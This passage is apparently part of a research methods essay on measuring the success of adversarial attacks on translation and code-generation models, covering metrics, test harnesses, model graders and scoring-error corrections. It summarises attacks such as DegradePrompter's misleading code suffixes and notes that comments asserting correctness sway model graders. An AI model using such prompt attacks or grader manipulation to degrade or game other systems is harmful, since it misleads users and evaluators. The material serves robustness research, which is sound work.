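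The same concern applies to ordinary translation systems that produce several candidate translations and keep the one a quality metric rates highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that rankings based on automatic metrics may favour such systems. They say the official ranking would be based on human evaluation, which is more reliable. An attack that searches for a low score exploits the same weakness in automatic metrics, though for the opposite purpose.

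Whether an attack appears to have worked can also depend on the metric. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) measures the similarity between the original and edited source, then subtracts the similarity between their translations. A positive difference means that the translation changed more than the source. For an attack that scrambled letters and words, the difference was 0.20 in BLEU and 0.25 in chrF. It was −0.01 in BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations, so by that metric the translation changed no more than the source.

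That near-zero result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. In one example, scrambling turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into near-gibberish, and the English–Russian system returned more gibberish in Latin letters. BERTScore values also tend to fall near the top of the scale. In TransFool's experiments they stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 for every attack, even where another similarity measure ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. The difference between two scores in such a narrow range will nearly always be close to zero, so a fixed threshold or a required relative fall of one half would make almost every attack on translation look like a failure.

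Schmidtová and colleagues found that errors in the instruction made models more likely to reply in the wrong language, and that COMET does not penalize this. A good Russian translation can get a high score when the prompt asked for Ukrainian. They reported chrF alongside COMET because COMET is known to be unreliable on unusual outputs, which attacks try to produce. Before using MetricX in a success rule, the evaluator should check whether it gives lower scores to a few correct translations into the wrong language and a few outputs that answer the source question instead of translating it.

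Asking a language model to grade the translation is more flexible, but the grades can be too noisy for verdicts on single sentences. Schmidtová and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate translations from the 2024 competition, using a grading prompt known to rank whole systems well. Even with no errors in the prompt, its ratings of single sentences had a correlation of only 0.16 with human scores. Replies in the wrong format were given a rating of zero, which may explain part of the weak result, and a stronger model would probably do better. Michel and colleagues found higher correlations for BLEU, but they used different sentences and rating methods. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model grader is worse than BLEU, only that it isn't automatically an improvement.

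The kind of question a grader is asked seems to matter. Even people find it hard to rate a translation from 0 to 100, but it is usually easy to tell whether an output translates the source question or answers it. Newer metrics and graders can therefore fix some of BLEU's faults if the evaluator gives each a separate task. A language detector can catch outputs in the wrong language, a model can label those that do the wrong task, and a learned metric can compare the rest with the reference. The evaluator can also ask a model whether the perturbed output contradicts the reference or leaves anything out. That question is much better suited than an overall quality rating to catching errors such as "rejected" for "approved", though the model's answers need checking against human verdicts before anyone relies on them.

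### Choosing and reporting a threshold

Any numeric metric needs a cut-off. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets one from examples. Its attacks try to make a system output a chosen sentence. For each chosen sentence, ChatGPT-4 wrote six paraphrases, such as "you should be ashamed of yourself" for "shame on you". The lowest similarity between the chosen sentence and any of its paraphrases became the threshold for counting an output as equivalent.

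An evaluator of untargeted attacks can use the same idea in reverse and count an attack as successful if the output scores below the lowest-scoring acceptable paraphrase. Scoring some translations known to be wrong helps check whether that threshold works. In the budget example, the paraphrase scores 24.1 and the reversal 59.5, so any BLEU threshold that counts the reversal as a successful attack also counts the paraphrase.

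If it is unclear which threshold to use, researchers can report the success rate for a range of thresholds. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of image attacks on multimodal models, does this for 19 models. An attack counts as successful if the model's descriptions of the altered image and the attacker's target image are similar enough. The main results use a similarity threshold of 0.5, and an appendix repeats them for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

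A plot of this kind would be especially informative for TransFool. Among its successful edits on Marian English–French, BLEU fell by 66% on average, to 34% of the clean score, which is not far below the 40% at which the search stopped. A stricter rule, such as requiring BLEU to fall below 30% of the clean score, would probably remove many of those successes unless the search also ran longer.

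## Code generation: running tests and asking a model to grade

A program can be run, so an evaluator can check what it does instead of how closely it resembles a reference. Most studies of attacks on programming prompts use tests, which pair sample inputs with the outputs a correct program should give. Tests are far better than a BLEU threshold for judging single outputs, but they contain mistakes, and some tasks have no tests. Some evaluators instead ask a language model to grade the code, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

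### Why similar text is a poor sign of a correct program

*NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The problem asks how many distinct characters a string contains, "regardless of case". The code model StarCoder solved it. When one word in the prompt was repeated ("does it it consist of"), the model wrote nearly the same program but left out the case handling. The table compares both programs, and an invented third one, with StarCoder's first answer. For BLEU, each bracket and dot counts as a word here.

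| Program | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `return len(set(string.lower()))` | Yes | 100 |
| `return len(set(string))` | No | 46 |
| `chars = {c.lower() for c in string}` and then `return len(chars)` | Yes | 21 |

The wrong program scores more than twice as high as the correct alternative, so no threshold can sort them properly.

CodeBLEU, a score designed for programs, averages four parts: ordinary BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, the overlap between the two programs' syntax trees, and the overlap in how values pass between variables. Renaming variables therefore affects CodeBLEU less than BLEU. But CodeBLEU still measures resemblance, and a missing `.lower()` changes only a small part of the syntax tree.

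In *CodeAttack*, Jha and Reddy (2023) edit a piece of code that a model has to translate into another programming language or repair, and they count the attack as successful if the model's CodeBLEU score drops by at least a set amount. When CodeT5 translated C# into Java, its average score fell from 73.99 to 61.72, and the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time. When the task was to repair Java functions, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, although the average score fell by only 7.9 points. Unless some failed attacks raised the score, the required drop can't have been more than about 8 points, and a model could lose that many by choosing different variable names.

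Jha and Reddy could not run the programs because their data consisted of fragments that do not compile. Three people checked a sample of the edited fragments and found valid syntax in 70% of the C#, 60% of the Java and 76% of the Python. Many of the inputs were therefore broken code with no agreed correct translation. In one example, the attack changed the type `byte` to `bytes` and CodeBLEU fell by 20 points. A translator that faithfully kept the change would lose points because the reference translates the original code. TextFooler, which Jha and Reddy ran for comparison, damaged the same line more, changing `public override void` to "audiences revoked canceling".

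*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) measured how much a comparison of text can miss. Models wrote queries for Joern, a tool that searches source code for patterns such as a path from user input to a database, with 20 requests run three times each. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the queries directly, 16 of the 60 (26.7%) were identical to the reference query, but 26 (43.3%) returned the same results. Exact matching therefore missed 10 of the 26 queries that worked. Checking only that a query runs would be even less useful, since 98.3% ran without an error.

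Comparing results can also count a wrong query as correct. Narasimhan ran each pair of queries on a single software project, where a wrong query may return the right list by chance. Running them on several projects would catch some of these cases.

### Passing before the edit and failing after it

The usual rule for code is that an attack succeeds if the program written from the clean prompt passes every test and the program written from the edited prompt fails at least one. Hossen and Hei (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, write this as two conditions:

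$$F(M(x),\,x) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad F(M(x_{\text{adv}}),\,x) = 0$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is the original prompt and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the edited one. $F$ takes a program and a task, and equals 1 if the program solves the task and 0 otherwise. The task is $x$ both times $F$ is used, so the program written from the edited prompt still has to solve the original task.

The rule treats a program that gets one unusual input wrong the same as one that crashes on every input, so it is worth recording whether each failure was a wrong output, a crash, a timeout or a reply with no code.

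Most studies report averages instead of applying the rule to each problem. The standard average is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. If an evaluator samples $n$ programs for a problem and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for $k$ tries is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which for $k = 1$ is simply $c/n$. Hossen and Hei sampled ten programs per problem with some randomness in the choice of words. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* uses only the model's most likely output. Both call the result pass@1, but the first measures how often the model succeeds and the second whether its favourite answer is right.

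Random sampling can make the two-condition rule count an attack as successful when the edit had no effect. Suppose a model solves certain problems half the time, whatever the wording. If the evaluator runs each prompt once, half of the problems solved with the clean prompt will fail with the edited one. The evaluator can turn the randomness off, or measure its effect by running the clean prompt twice and counting how many verdicts change.

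Hossen and Hei's attack, DegradePrompter, asks GPT-4 Turbo to write one to three lines of misleading code or comments, which go after the problem. For comparison they also added lines from a handwritten list, picked at random, such as `flag = 0` and `# Optimize the code for maximum performance.` They report the relative fall in pass@1:

$$\frac{\text{pass@1(clean)} - \text{pass@1(attacked)}}{\text{pass@1(clean)}}$$

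They call this the correctness degradation rate. Others call it relative degradation, robust drop or performance drop rate (PDR). On HumanEval the results were:

| Model | Clean pass@1 | With a handwritten suffix (relative fall) | With a DegradePrompter suffix (relative fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoCoder 15B | 38.0% | 17.8% (53.2%) | 25.8% (32.1%) |
| CodeLlama 7B | 40.1% | 29.8% (25.7%) | 29.9% (25.4%) |
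| WizardCoder 15B | 55.3% | 37.6% (32.0%) | 36.3% (34.4%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.6% | 70.6% (2.8%) | 61.2% (15.7%) |
| Phind 34B | 73.4% | 70.2% (4.4%) | 60.7% (17.3%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.8% | 65.4% (12.6%) | 56.2% (24.9%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 82.3% | 82.9% (−0.7%) | 62.6% (23.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.5% (1.3%) | 90.2% (2.7%) |

Handwritten suffixes reduced the performance of the five open-source models in the table by between 2.8% and 53.2%. The generated suffixes did more damage than the handwritten ones to the stronger models, but the handwritten ones did about as much damage or more to the two weakest.

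These figures differ from attack success rates because an edit can repair programs as well as break them, and the PDR subtracts the repairs. With one program per prompt, the PDR equals the ASR minus the ratio of repaired problems to eligible ones. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the ASR was 25%, but the PDR is 12.5% because the edit also corrected 10 wrong answers. Claude 3's result of −0.7% therefore means that the suffixes repaired slightly more programs than they broke, though they may still have broken some.

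Some failures may also reflect reasonable readings of the prompt. One handwritten suffix includes `left, right = 0, len(nums) - 1`, although many problems have no list called `nums`. If a model keeps the line, as a user might want, its program crashes on those problems. Hossen and Hei then warned the models that the problem might contain misleading code and told them to ignore it. On HumanEval, the warning recovered more than half of the performance lost to DegradePrompter for 8 of 12 models, and 95% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those models could evidently solve the problems, so many of their failures probably came from treating the extra lines as part of the request.

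### Edits to the task description

Other studies edit the plain-language description. Chen and colleagues asked 52 people who had used language models for programming which slips occur in practice, and kept the 18 kinds that most of them recognised. These slips lowered the performance of six code models by about 5% to 6% on average and by up to 21.2%. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, found that edits to words did more harm than edits to whole sentences, while edits to single characters had mixed results.

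*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) separates three kinds of fault. It reports that leaving out details lowered pass@1 by up to 15% on HumanEval and on MBPP, a larger set of simple Python problems. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both lost nearly 10% this way. Vague wording did moderate harm, and faults in syntax and formatting did hardly any.

As with the words that Ismailov and Asanova deleted, the loss shows fragility only if the rest of the prompt still specifies the task. The faults did much less harm on LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style problems with longer descriptions. The paper attributes this to the sample inputs and outputs, saying they let the models work out what was missing. A failure on a problem that still has such samples is therefore better evidence that the model is fragile.

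The result also depends on how a study combines the outcomes from several edited versions of one problem. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) made five versions of each prompt with each editing method. Under their strict rule, a model solves a problem only if the programs from all five versions pass. Their lenient rule requires only three. When they edited Java descriptions, the performance of InCoder 1B, a small model, fell by up to 90% under the strict rule, while some edits to Java prompts seemed to help slightly under the lenient one.

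Rabbi and colleagues also report the share of problems whose verdict changed in either direction, which would be 30% in the example of 100 questions. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) notes that earlier robustness studies of code generation all rely on aggregate measures such as the attack success rate.

### Weak tests and narrow tests

HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the version of MBPP that Hossen and Hei used has 3.1. A faulty program can easily pass so few tests. EvalPlus, an extension of HumanEval, raises the average to 764 by adding inputs that ChatGPT wrote and automatically generated variations of them. Rabbi and colleagues translated these tests into Java, C++ and JavaScript, raising the average from about 7 to more than 700.

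In one EvalPlus example, the task is to return the distinct numbers in a list in ascending order. A model wrote a Java program that puts the numbers into a hash set, which removes duplicates, and returns them without sorting. The program passes the original test because Java happens to list that test's numbers (0, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 123) in ascending order when they are in a hash set. Given negative numbers, it returns them in descending order (−1, −2, −3 and so on), so it fails EvalPlus's tests.

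The original tests had even missed errors in the reference solutions. Rabbi and colleagues had to correct 30 to 50 of the 164 solutions in each language before using the larger test set.

Weak tests distort both the choice of eligible inputs in an attack study and the verdict on the perturbed output. If an edit introduces a fault that the tests don't cover, the evaluator misses a successful attack. If the clean program was faulty but passed, and the perturbed program has a different fault that the tests catch, the evaluator records a success even though the edit didn't break a correct program. Stronger tests can therefore raise or lower the ASR.

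Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, looked for the most obvious faults in CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python problems. They ran the reference solutions, then empty functions, and then functions that only return a fixed value such as 0 or null:

| What they found | Java problems removed | Python problems removed |
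|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails its own tests | 20 | 39 |
| An empty function passes | 9 | 0 |
| A function that only returns a fixed value passes | 17 | 1 |
| Problems left | 184 | 190 |

They had to discard 86 of the 460 problems. These checks take little time, so anyone planning an attack study could run them first. Tests that accept an empty function would be especially misleading if an edit made the model write a stub instead of a solution.

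Tests can also be too narrow. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in software projects and judges the results with tests. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test might require a particular error message that isn't in the task description. If an edit to the prompt led a model to choose another valid solution, such a test would wrongly count the attack as successful. Adding more tests or checking that the reference solution passes doesn't solve this problem. The evaluator needs several correct solutions written in different ways and should examine any test that rejects one of them.

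OpenAI's other reason was that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. This could bias an attack study in the opposite direction, because a model that has memorized a solution may reproduce it however the prompt is edited.

### When the edit breaks the tests instead of the program

A test harness is software that extracts the code from the model's reply, runs it and compares the results. An edit to the prompt can interfere with the harness. In an example from Rabbi and colleagues, a typo changed the JavaScript function name `greatestCommonDivisor` to `grewtestCommonDivisor`. The model had solved the problem with the correct spelling, but with the typo it wrote a program that returns 15 instead of 5 as the greatest common divisor of 25 and 15, so this counts as a real success for the attack.

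If the tests had still called the function by its old name, however, every program with the new name would have failed, including correct ones. Calling only the new name could also fail correct programs, because a model may reasonably correct the typo. The harness should accept both names.

HumanEval carries a similar risk because its standard harness joins the prompt to the model's continuation and runs them as one program. If an edit puts a stray space into the function's header, the program can't run, no matter what the model writes. Attaching the continuation to the original header solves this, unless the edit renamed something the continuation uses.

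Romanou and colleagues report a near-total collapse in HumanEval performance after word-level edits, which they attribute to models copying the edits into their code. After an edit that split words, one output contained `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The logic is right, but Python can't run it. The user would have no working program, so it is fair to count the attack as successful. But this failure differs from not accounting for upper and lower case, and pass@1 alone doesn't distinguish the two. If the edit also split names in the code that the model had to continue, the model could either copy a name that Python doesn't allow or depart from the prompt. Rabbi and colleagues reduced this risk by using a parser to find the names and types in a description and protecting them from edits.

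The step that extracts the code can fail too. Hossen and Hei told the models to put their code between triple backticks. If an edit to the prompt makes a model leave out the backticks, a strict harness finds no program and records a failure.

Test results are also wrong if the edit changes the task but the tests stay the same, as happened when Ismailov and Asanova reversed a word in each problem. In *BREAK-THE-CHAIN*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 LeetCode problems in several ways, one of which reversed the goal. When they read the outputs, they found programs that correctly solved the reversed problem but failed the tests, and others that passed because the model had ignored the reversal. They conclude that the scores for these edits do not measure how well the models handle a reversed goal.

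Another of their edits added constraints that they describe as irrelevant, such as a statement that the input is a palindrome, but a programmer could use that statement to write a shorter program that works only on palindromes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well the rewrites kept the original logic, and gave these edits an average of 3.82 out of 10, compared with 8.89 for problems retold as stories. The paper's tables give inconsistent figures for how far accuracy fell under several edits, so its analysis of individual outputs is more useful than its averages.

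### Setting up a model grader

A model grader is a model that is given a program and asked whether it is correct. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of such graders, notes that they can work without running the code or having a reference program, and can also judge qualities such as readability. Anyone using one in an attack study has to make several decisions, starting with what to give the grader as input.

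The grading model should read the original task, because that is what the program is supposed to do. Suppose a typo in the HumanEval problem changes "regardless of case" to "regardless of cast", and the model answers with `return len(set(string))`. A grader that reads the edited prompt may see no mention of upper and lower case and accept the program, so a successful attack is missed. An added comment that recommends an unsuitable method can cause the opposite error, a false success, if the grader reads the comment and rejects a correct program for ignoring it.

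If an edit changes the task, a grader given only the original prompt will reject programs that correctly follow the edited prompt, so the evaluator has to exclude such edits beforehand.

A reference program can show the grader requirements that the description leaves out. Crupi and colleagues withheld the reference to imitate code review, where there usually isn't one, but they expected it would help substantially. An evaluator who has a reference can include it and tell the grader to accept other methods. Test results are better kept for checking the grader, because a grader that sees them will probably copy them, including their errors.

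The simplest question put to the grading model in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) is "Does the code meet the requirement?", answered only yes or no. A score out of ten gives more detail but needs a cut-off, which the evaluator has to choose using programs already known to be right or wrong, before seeing the attack results. A yes-or-no question also involves a cut-off, because the grader must decide whether a program that fails only on an empty list meets the requirement. It helps to tell the grader to answer no if any permitted input gives a wrong result, and to ignore style and speed.

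The grader should judge programs from clean and perturbed prompts with the same instructions and without being told which is which. If it rejects a program, the evaluator can ask it for an input on which the program fails and, if the code can be run, try that input. Jin and Chen propose a related check for when a grader rejects a program and offers a corrected version. They run both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests to see whether the supposed correction changes the results.

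### How often graders disagree with tests

A grader can hide a successful attack by accepting a wrong program generated from the perturbed prompt, or count a failed attack as a success by rejecting a correct one. If it rejects a correct program generated from the clean prompt, an eligible input is dropped from the evaluation. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections are more common, so an evaluator needs the rate of each.

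Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct, using only problems that had passed their checks. The same eight models had written some of the functions, and human programmers had written the rest. Each model read the problem description and the function, and the researchers compared its verdict with the test results. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate grader, but it accepted half of the functions that failed their tests. The smaller models could not grade the functions adequately.

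That 50% may be somewhat too high an estimate of the grader's own errors, because some of the functions that GPT-4 Turbo accepted and the tests rejected may have been correct. The researchers had looked for tests that accept empty functions or reject the reference solution, but those checks would not reveal tests that reject other valid solutions.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found the opposite tendency on three sets of simpler problems. It reports a recognition rate, apparently the share of correct programs that the grader accepted, for a direct question and two more elaborate prompts:

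| Grader | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct question | 52.4% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Two-phase reflection | 72.0% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | Comparison of behaviour | 85.4% | 68.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct question | 59.1% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Two-phase reflection | 67.7% | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Comparison of behaviour | 73.8% | 62.5% | 85.0% |
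| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct question | 78.0% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Two-phase reflection | 82.9% | 66.1% | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Comparison of behaviour | 78.0% | 62.7% | 82.5% |

A grading prompt that works on one set of problems may fail on another. In the paper's table, two-phase reflection raised GPT-4o's rate by 20 points on HumanEval but lowered it by 15 on MBPP. That drop is one of the exceptions to the paper's claim that the elaborate prompts are better for every model and dataset.

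Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge programs when they reported a 66% success rate for attacks on code. With the direct question, GPT-4o would have rejected nearly half of HumanEval's correct programs, and an evaluator who counted each rejection as a successful attack would report a success rate of about 48% with no attack at all. Zheng and colleagues used a different grading prompt and different problems, so this doesn't show that their figure is wrong, but the figure is hard to interpret without the grader's error rates.

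Jin and Chen extended this kind of test to both errors. They gave five graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks from the same three sources. The graders often rejected correct programs and accepted some faulty ones. They misjudged programs more often when asked for an explanation and a corrected version than when asked the direct question.

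This seems to contradict the results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose question-answering grader improved when it followed a step-by-step procedure. The difference may be due to the order of the answer. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't improve the verdict. The prompt also asks for a correction, which may suggest to the grader that there is something to correct. A fairer test of whether reasoning helps would have the grader work through some inputs before answering.

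The studies also disagree about which error is more common. Crupi and colleagues used functions from real projects and mistakes that models had made on their own. Jin and Chen used textbook-style exercises, with faults such as a wrong operator or a missing step. The studies also used different graders and prompts. Evaluators can't know whether a grader is too strict or too lenient until they measure it on the kind of program their study will produce. Most of these graders date from 2023 to 2025, and current models are probably better, but that also needs measuring.

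### Comments, names and style

A grader that doesn't run the code has to work out what it does by reading, and models can find this difficult. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CODECRASH*, asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs. Answering directly, GPT-4o was right on 71% of one set and 65% of the other. The researchers then added text that contradicted the code or changed its appearance, without changing what the program does. Averaged over the models and both sets, accuracy fell as follows:

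| Change to the program | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading messages in print statements | 13.3 |
| Plausible but false hints about the result | 11.1 |
| Useless extra code | 6.5 |
| Names replaced by placeholders | 4.6 |

A grader that relies on a false comment about a loop is likely to misjudge the loop, although grading is a different task from predicting an output. Models that reason at length before answering were less affected by most of these changes.

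Model graders show similar weaknesses when they judge programs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) gave them pairs of programs that do the same thing and differ only in appearance. Verdicts became more favourable with longer variable names, claims of authority and comments asserting that the code is correct, and less favourable with comments describing a different task. Every grader tested was affected in all five programming languages, and larger models were not reliably better. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that graders are also influenced by the order of the options and the length of the code, and tend to favour their own output. It notes that many earlier studies looked at one bias or one task at a time, which makes the effects hard to compare.

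As with string matching, a grader's bias does the most harm when the edit changes the feature the grader responds to. Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually explained its code in comments when given the original problem, but not when the problem was retold as a game. If comments make a grader more lenient, it will accept programs written for the original problem more often than equally good ones written for the retold version, and the ASR will be too high. More programs failed the tests after that edit, so a grader's bias would have exaggerated a real effect.

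Attacks that use misleading comments, such as DegradePrompter, carry another risk, because the model may copy a comment into its program. The grader will then read that comment even if it isn't shown the edited prompt.

Removing comments from both programs before grading avoids much of this. Lam and colleagues parsed each program and wrote it back out as code, which deletes comments and standardises the layout but leaves misleading print statements in place. Replacing variable names as well could make grading worse, because it lowered the accuracy of output prediction by 8 points on human-written programs. The simplest precaution against graders favouring their own output is to grade with a different model from the one under attack.

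### When a grader is defensible

If a task has sound tests, there is little reason to replace them with a model grader. The grader can still help find bad tests, because a person can read the programs on which it and the tests disagree.

If a task has no tests but does have a reference program that runs, a model can write test inputs, as ChatGPT did for EvalPlus. The evaluator can then run the reference program and the generated program on those inputs and compare the outputs. Suggesting inputs that the task allows is easier than judging whether a program is correct, and mistakes in the inputs are also easier to notice than mistakes in judgment.

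A model grader is easier to defend when the code can't be run, perhaps because it needs a private database or special equipment, or when the task is open-ended, such as designing a small game. For open-ended tasks, it may be best to ask the grader about separate requirements, such as whether the game keeps score, rather than whether the program is correct.

The evaluator then has to validate the grader on programs from the attack, using the same kind of random samples as for a containment check. Programmers should label these programs without seeing the grader's output. If no one can run the programs, a second set of similar tasks that do have tests can add evidence, as long as the same model writes the programs and the evaluator applies the same edits. Textbook exercises would be a poor substitute for functions from a large project.

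Suppose the sample contains 100 perturbed programs, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. The grader accepts 54 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the programmers on 84 of the 100, but it rejects 10% of right programs and accepts 25% of wrong ones. With only 40 wrong programs in the sample, the true rate at which it accepts wrong programs could plausibly be from about 12% to 38%.

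## How scoring errors and repeated tries change the measured rate

A scorer that is right more than 90% of the time can still produce an attack success rate (ASR) well above the true one, especially when real successes are rare. Repeated tries add to the error because each new output is another opportunity for the scorer to make a mistake and for the model to fail by chance. An evaluator can correct some of this error with arithmetic and measure the rest with control runs.

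### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let $t$ be the true ASR, $q$ the share of wrong outputs that the scorer catches, and $e$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = tq + (1-t)e$$

If an attack really breaks 100 of 1,000 eligible inputs, $t$ is 10%. A scorer that detects 95% of wrong outputs finds 95 of those 100. If it also flags 8% of the 900 acceptable outputs as wrong, it adds 72 false successes. The measured rate is then 167/1,000, or 16.7%, and 43% of the reported successes are false, even though the scorer labels 92% of all outputs correctly.

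With this scorer, an edit that broke nothing would still have a measured ASR of 8%. At high true rates, the measured ASR is too low because missed successes outnumber false ones. For example, a true rate of 80% would be measured as 77.6%.

Solving for $t$ gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{m-e}{q-e} = \frac{0.167-0.08}{0.95-0.08} = 0.10$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. It also works for any other yes-or-no verdict, such as a string match or a BLEU threshold.

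### When the correction fails

The evaluator has to estimate $q$ and $e$ from human-labelled outputs, and small samples give rough estimates. If the 8% came from 8 mistakes on 100 acceptable outputs, the true figure could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. With those values, the formula gives a true ASR of 14% and 2% respectively, so the corrected 10% is quite uncertain.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not similar. On hand-labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A program then repeated the correction for these errors 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new error rates consistent with those counts. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval.

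A weak scorer makes the correction unstable because the formula divides by $q - e$. If a scorer catches 60% of wrong outputs and flags 40% of acceptable ones, a chance error of 2 points in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one. If $q$ equals $e$, the verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

The worst failures come from correcting the measured rate with error rates estimated on different outputs. Suppose the scorer catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable clean outputs, but an edit makes the answers wordier and the scorer wrongly flags 8% of those. If the edit breaks nothing, the true rate is 0% but the measured rate is 8%, and correcting it with the clean error rate gives (8 − 3)/(95 − 3), or 5.4%. Testing more inputs would only make the evaluator more confident in this false result. The labelled sample used to estimate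 the error rates therefore has to come from perturbed outputs, on inputs that the scorer accepted before the edit.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how far this can go. Two models answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large graded them. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The estimates of that difference were:

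| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one set of error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

$q - e$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both models made a wrong result worse, while using separate rates gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the average of the hand labels and uses the grader only to adjust it, with less weight on the grader when it is poor. Its estimate had the right direction but still missed the true difference. An attack study compares clean and perturbed outputs instead of two models. If the error rates differ this much between them, labeling more outputs by hand is better than looking for a better formula.

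Using the same correction for two models can distort the gap between them even when the grader's error rates look similar for both. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in the grader's quality between the two models, but the shared correction gave a gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3.

### The same prompt can give different answers

A language model normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different outputs, though in principle it should always give the same one.

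*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but a containment check that looks for "Queens" could mark the 8 as wrong.

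The texts differ because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, which depends on what other users are doing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order stayed fixed, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

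Small numerical differences are more likely to change a long output than a short one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations with the usual 16-bit numbers, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On MATH500, a larger test, the standard deviation with 16-bit numbers was about 1 point.

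Evaluators who use commercial models usually control none of this. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject the temperature setting. Other models accept it, but their output can still vary at temperature zero. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) collected 120 outputs per model at that setting, 20 for each of six cases. GPT-4.1 produced 120 distinct texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33.

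Different texts can get the same verdict, so what matters for an ASR is how often the verdict changes. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 verdicts (5.4%) changed between two runs, and a third of those changes were on coding tasks. The paper warns that two runs are not enough to distinguish ordinary variation from a temporary server fault during one of them.

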